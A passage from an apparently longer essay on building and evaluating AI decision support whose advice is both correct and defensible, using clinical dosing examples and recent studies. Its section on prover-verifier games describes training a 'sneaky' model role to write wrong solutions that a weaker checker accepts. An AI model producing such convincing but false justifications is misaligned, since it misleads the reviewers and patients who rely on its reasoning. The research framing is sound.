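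Experiments suggest that many people wouldn't ask for reasons. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported in 2023 that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and that this advice influenced people's judgments more than they realized. In a later experiment by the same researchers, people followed advice that came without an argument about as readily as advice that came with one, including when they thought it came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suspect that advice of any kind offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

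These were imaginary emergencies involving strangers, so people may be more careful when the advice is about their own children. But in a 2024 study by Calissa Leslie-Miller and colleagues, 116 parents read texts on children's health without knowing whether ChatGPT or an expert had written them, and they trusted ChatGPT's texts at least as much as the expert's. If the mother is like most of these people, she won't miss having a reason until her daughter asks for one.

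### Correct proofs and authors who can't explain them

Theoretical computer scientists have recently begun to demand understanding as well as correct results. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of their leading conferences, and its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems even if the authors don't understand the problems or why anyone cares about them. STOC therefore requires every submission to its 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the work.

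According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, author videos should last 20 to 30 minutes, cover the key ideas and main difficulties, and reflect the authors' own understanding. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

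This is an unusually clear test of whether understanding matters apart from correctness, because a mathematical paper already contains its reasons. The proof has to be complete without the video, and authors can't use the video to fill a gap or correct an error, so any expert can get the reasons from the paper. The video shows whether the author has grasped those reasons, and that grasp is very close to what Hills says Eleanor lacks.

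The organisers' arguments are mostly practical. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, so the committee needs ways to keep the numbers down. It also wants the conference to be a useful place to meet, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions is no use to the audience. These arguments don't show that authors owe anyone an understanding of their results, but they do show that a community can lose something, such as a sense of which problem to try next, when correct results arrive without people who understand them.

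The rule could still keep an important theorem off the programme because its author is a bad speaker. But STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to submit every paper to a public archive before the deadline, so other researchers can use the theorem whether or not the conference accepts it. The demand for understanding therefore does fairly little harm there. A hospital that withheld the correct dose until the physician could explain it would be putting the physician's education ahead of the patient's treatment.

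## How can AI advice be built and tested to be both correct and defensible?

Even when a hospital can give a patient the correct dose immediately, it may still want reasons for that dose that somebody can check. Developers have tried to provide such reasons by changing what the physician sees, how the system reaches a decision, what the hospital records and how they train the model to argue. Each design has drawbacks, and few of the tests show whether it helps anyone catch a wrong decision.

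### What people want to pass on

For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors about a mock system that recommends drug doses and five computer science teachers about one that places students in courses. They sorted the answers into 12 kinds of information and 60 things people would do with it, including sharing a decision or its rationale with someone else.

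People most often asked for links to sources they already trusted, such as practice guidelines for doctors and state standards for teachers. They also wanted to know why colleagues had accepted or rejected the same advice. Finally, they wanted to know how a decision would affect patients, students and parents, and they often planned to use this information when talking to others. One teacher who read that the system was 95% accurate asked what would happen to the other 5%. One doctor wanted to see what each drug cost, to judge whether patients could afford it.

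These are things people say they would use, and nobody tested whether they help.

People affected by a decision may need a justification of the system behind it. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) propose that a justification should state the system's values, include several points of view, invite disagreement and suit the person who receives it. Their example is a program that an Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. A jobseeker would read the agency's ethical principles alongside arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm her. This could help her challenge the whole system, but it wouldn't show whether her own rating was right. Kolářová and Schmude haven't tested their principles, and they warn that developers can tune justifications to satisfy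 the reader while the system discriminates, unless factual explanations back the justifications up.

### Evidence for every option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, and three chose Bluster.

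Miller thinks decision support should work like Prudence, a design he calls evaluative AI. In the antibiotic case, the physician might see this:

| | 1 gram | 2 grams |
|---|---|---|
| For | The guideline gives this dose. | This morning's test shows fast clearance, and hospital policy then allows a higher dose. |
| Against | With fast clearance, the drug may never reach a useful level. | If his kidneys start to fail, the drug could build up and cause seizures. |

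She could use the table to explain to a panel why she rejected the guideline dose. It would also give her a ready-made argument for the wrong dose if she already preferred it. Miller recommends the design for important, infrequent decisions that a person is accountable for, when there is time to explore the options. An infection in intensive care may not leave enough time.

Tests of the idea have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people decided more accurately with evidence than with recommendations and relied less on the system when it was wrong, although they also relied on it slightly too little when it was right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and people hardly engaged with the evidence. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*,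 tested an assistant that only summarises the notes a person has made about two options. In two experiments with 54 people each, users chose more accurately and felt more confident than people without it.

A design can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many. Suppose two physicians each treat 100 patients who need 2 grams and 100 who need 1 gram. The cautious one undertreats 31 patients and overtreats 7, while the bold one undertreats 7 and overtreats 31, so each makes 38 mistakes.

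Signal detection theory separates skill from caution. If H is the share of patients needing 2 grams who get it, and F the share of the others who get it, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Both physicians have a d′ of 2, so they are equally good at telling the patients apart. The cautious one has a c of 0.5 and the bold one −0.5, which means that the bold one acts on weaker evidence.

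In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures with 290 people in Britain, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a group with a given theme. Some people had no AI, some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and others explored evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower with recommendations than with no AI, while evidence alone didn't change it significantly. The evidence-only group took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

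Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. It isn't obviously harmful, because people started out very cautious (c was about 1.16) and the recommendations made them less so, which might help a physician who tends to undertreat. But a hospital that measured only accuracy would miss the change.

### Decisions derived from written rules

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A language model first translates the trial's entry conditions and the patient's record into logical statements. It marks each fact as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unknown. A logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then makes the decision. The solver also finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse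 the decision, and a language model puts the result into words.

Suppose the hospital built its antibiotic system this way, with a policy of assuming normal kidney clearance when there is no test. If nobody had tested the accident victim, the system would recommend 1 gram, which is wrong. But it would also state this assumption and add that a test showing fast clearance would change the dose to 2 grams, so the physician would know which test to order.

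The solver didn't make VERDICT less accurate than systems that use only a language model. It matched the official answers on 83.8% of 363 patient-trial pairs with GPT-5-mini, and it beat the other systems on the study's main accuracy score. Of its 59 disagreements with the official answers, 31 came from handling missing information differently from the benchmark, and only 10 came from misreading the text.

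The design also requires somebody to write down the rules and decide what to assume when information is missing, which is much easier for trial entry than for a choice like Alice's between chemotherapy and comfort. The solver also applies a bad rule as consistently as a good one.

The VERDICT paper proposes a useful test of faithfulness, which is to change the facts a system gives as its reasons for rejecting a patient and check whether it then accepts the patient. Systems that used a language model to decide changed their decision in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician judged about a fifth of a sample of the edited records to be faulty, so the best of these systems' true rate could be as high as 81% (65 ÷ 80). The VERDICT system's design guarantees that it passes once the text is in logical form, but the translation into that form can still be wrong.

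The developers also asked one clinician to compare VERDICT's rationales with those of two other systems. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases in the first comparison, with three ties, and in 11 of 16 in the second. The developers had chosen the cases so that VERDICT's decision disagreed with the reference answer in half of them. In four cases in the first comparison, only the other system was right, but the clinician never preferred its rationale.

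Some of those reference answers may be wrong, since a panel of AI judges produced them and a clinician checked only some. A clear rationale for a wrong decision can also be valuable if it exposes the mistake. But the clinician chose which rationale was more useful, so the comparison doesn't show whether VERDICT's rationales help readers notice wrong decisions or make readers more likely to accept them.

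### Records of what was unsettled

A review panel often sees a decision months later, when the outcome makes the right choice look obvious. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that a record should let a later reader explain the decision, see its limits, repeat the reasoning and challenge it. He derives ten questions for a record to answer from these uses. Most are familiar, such as who decided and under which rule. Records more often leave out why the matter was unsettled, what the decision does not establish, what must stay true for the decision to hold, and where to send an objection.

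For the accident victim, a good record would say that the guideline and this morning's test pointed to different doses, and that the physician chose 2 grams under the hospital's policy on fast clearance. It would add that the dose depends on his clearance staying fast, that it sets no precedent for other accident patients, and that the pharmacist can ask for a review. She should write it when she decides, because readers can't tell a later account from a rationalisation. (A radiologist's reading before the AI result protects its author in a similar way.)

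Software can check whether each field in a record is filled in and whether the dates make sense. A reader has to judge whether the entries are specific enough to use, and only outside evidence can show whether they are true. Brandes demonstrates this with two invented records that both passed every automatic check. In one, he rewrote a split vote as unanimous. The other was truthful, but the decision maker had misapplied the rule, a mistake a reader could find by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence.

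Adding fields to a record doesn't guarantee better reasons. Brandes examined 25 public statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts, as EU law requires. A language model graded the statements and he checked its grades. Eighteen had no written explanation of why the item broke the rule, and one platform had filled a required field with the French word for "empty". He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. He did not test whether people with his kind of record find more mistakes.

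### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large language model at OpenAI to write solutions that a much smaller one could check. They used primary-school maths problems with known answers and repeated these steps:

1. The small model, called the verifier, sees right and wrong solutions and learns to tell them apart.
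2. The large model, called the prover, solves problems in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start another round.

Training on convincingness alone would reward any argument that persuades, even a false one. Here the verifier repeatedly sees the best false arguments the prover can produce, so the prover in its helpful role has to find a style that those arguments can't easily imitate. The researchers aim for completeness, meaning that the helpful role gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects wrong solutions however hard the prover tries. Soundness lowers b, the share of wrong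 decisions that come with an acceptable justification.

People who took no part in the training also benefited. They had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the model trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. After checker-based training, the model was much better at maths, and people judged its helpful solutions about as accurately as those it wrote before any of this training.

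The model trained to give readable reasons was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the readable model and 80% for the other. At those rates, a hospital using the readable model would get about 20 more wrong answers in every 100.

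Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite each solution for the checker without changing its answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, while their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. They used small, old models, and they acknowledge that the original method may have done badly partly because the model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people could check the translations.

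The translator keeps the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, as 43% of them were here, so catching the error depends on the checker. The translator's argument also isn't the reasoning that produced the answer, so a physician can't learn from it how the system arrived at a dose.

Both methods need a large supply of problems with known answers, which maths has but medicine mostly lacks. The original method also leaves the developer with a model that has practised writing convincing mistakes, because the same model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles under different instructions. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions as training went on.

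### Two assistants

Suppose a hospital can buy one of two AI assistants. Assistant A's advice is right 90% of the time, and a review panel accepts its justification 95% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong. Assistant B's advice is right 88% of the time. The panel accepts its justification 95% of the time when the advice is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Assistant A | Assistant B |
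|---|---|---|
| Right, panel accepts | 855 | 836 |
| Wrong, panel accepts | 95 | 48 |
| Right, panel rejects | 45 | 44 |
| Wrong, panel rejects | 5 | 72 |

So with A, the panel accepts right decisions in 85.5% of all cases and wrong ones in 9.5%. With B, it accepts right decisions in 83.6% of cases and wrong ones in 4.8%. Among the decisions the panel accepts, 90% are right with A, the same as before, and 94.6% are right with B, up from 88%.

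If physicians follow the advice regardless of what the panel thinks, or the panel meets only after treatment, A is better because it gets 20 more patients right. B is better when a rejection can still change the treatment. For example, if rejected cases go to a specialist who always finds the right dose, the hospital makes 905 right decisions using A and 952 using B. On these assumptions, B would still match A if its accuracy fell to about 76%.

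B causes more delay than A because it sends 116 cases to the specialist instead of 50. It prevents 47 wrong treatments but makes 66 extra referrals, so it is worth using if a referral does less than about 71% as much harm as a wrong treatment (47 ÷ 66). That is probably true when a lender refers a loan application to a colleague, but may not be in intensive care.

If there is no specialist and rejected advice goes unused, B loses 19 right decisions and avoids 47 wrong ones. B is still better unless a wrong decision does less than 40% as much harm as a right one does good.

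### What an evaluation should report

A buyer who looked only at accuracy or only at how often the panel accepts the advice would choose A. An evaluation of defensible advice therefore needs at least four results:

- **Accuracy**, weighted by how much harm each kind of mistake does.
- **Citation support**, with a separate figure for the statements that the recommendation depends on.
- **Faithfulness**, measured by changing the stated reasons and seeing whether the recommendation changes.
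- **How well a sceptical third party can tell wrong decisions from right ones**, reported as two acceptance rates, one for right decisions and one for wrong ones.

The last result can also be expressed as d′. A scores 0, because the panel accepts right and wrong decisions equally often, and B scores about 1.9.

These results can point in different directions. With a supportive-looking citation, for example, dermatology physicians accepted more right advice and more wrong advice. The main experiments on the designs above also leave out different things:

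| Design | Accuracy | Citation support | Faithfulness | Could readers spot wrong decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a recommendation (word puzzles) | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested only on the people deciding |
| VERDICT | Tested | One clinician's ratings | Tested | Not tested |
| Fuller decision records | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Checker-based training | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested on maths, with 45 seconds each |
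| Checker-based training with a translator | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested only with an AI checker |

A hospital could fill the last column for the antibiotic system by using old cases in which experts now agree on the right dose. The system would write the best justification it could for the right dose in some cases and for a wrong dose in others. Pharmacists who don't know which doses are right would see the whole chart, accept or reject each justification, and be paid for every correct verdict. The hospital could repeat the test with only the written justification, which is usually all a patient's family has.

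The test needs many wrong decisions, but an accurate system makes few. To estimate B's 40% to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital would need roughly 90 wrong decisions, and collecting them would take about 770 ordinary cases. Planting wrong doses is quicker, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the system's own, so the hospital should include as many of the system's real mistakes as it can find.
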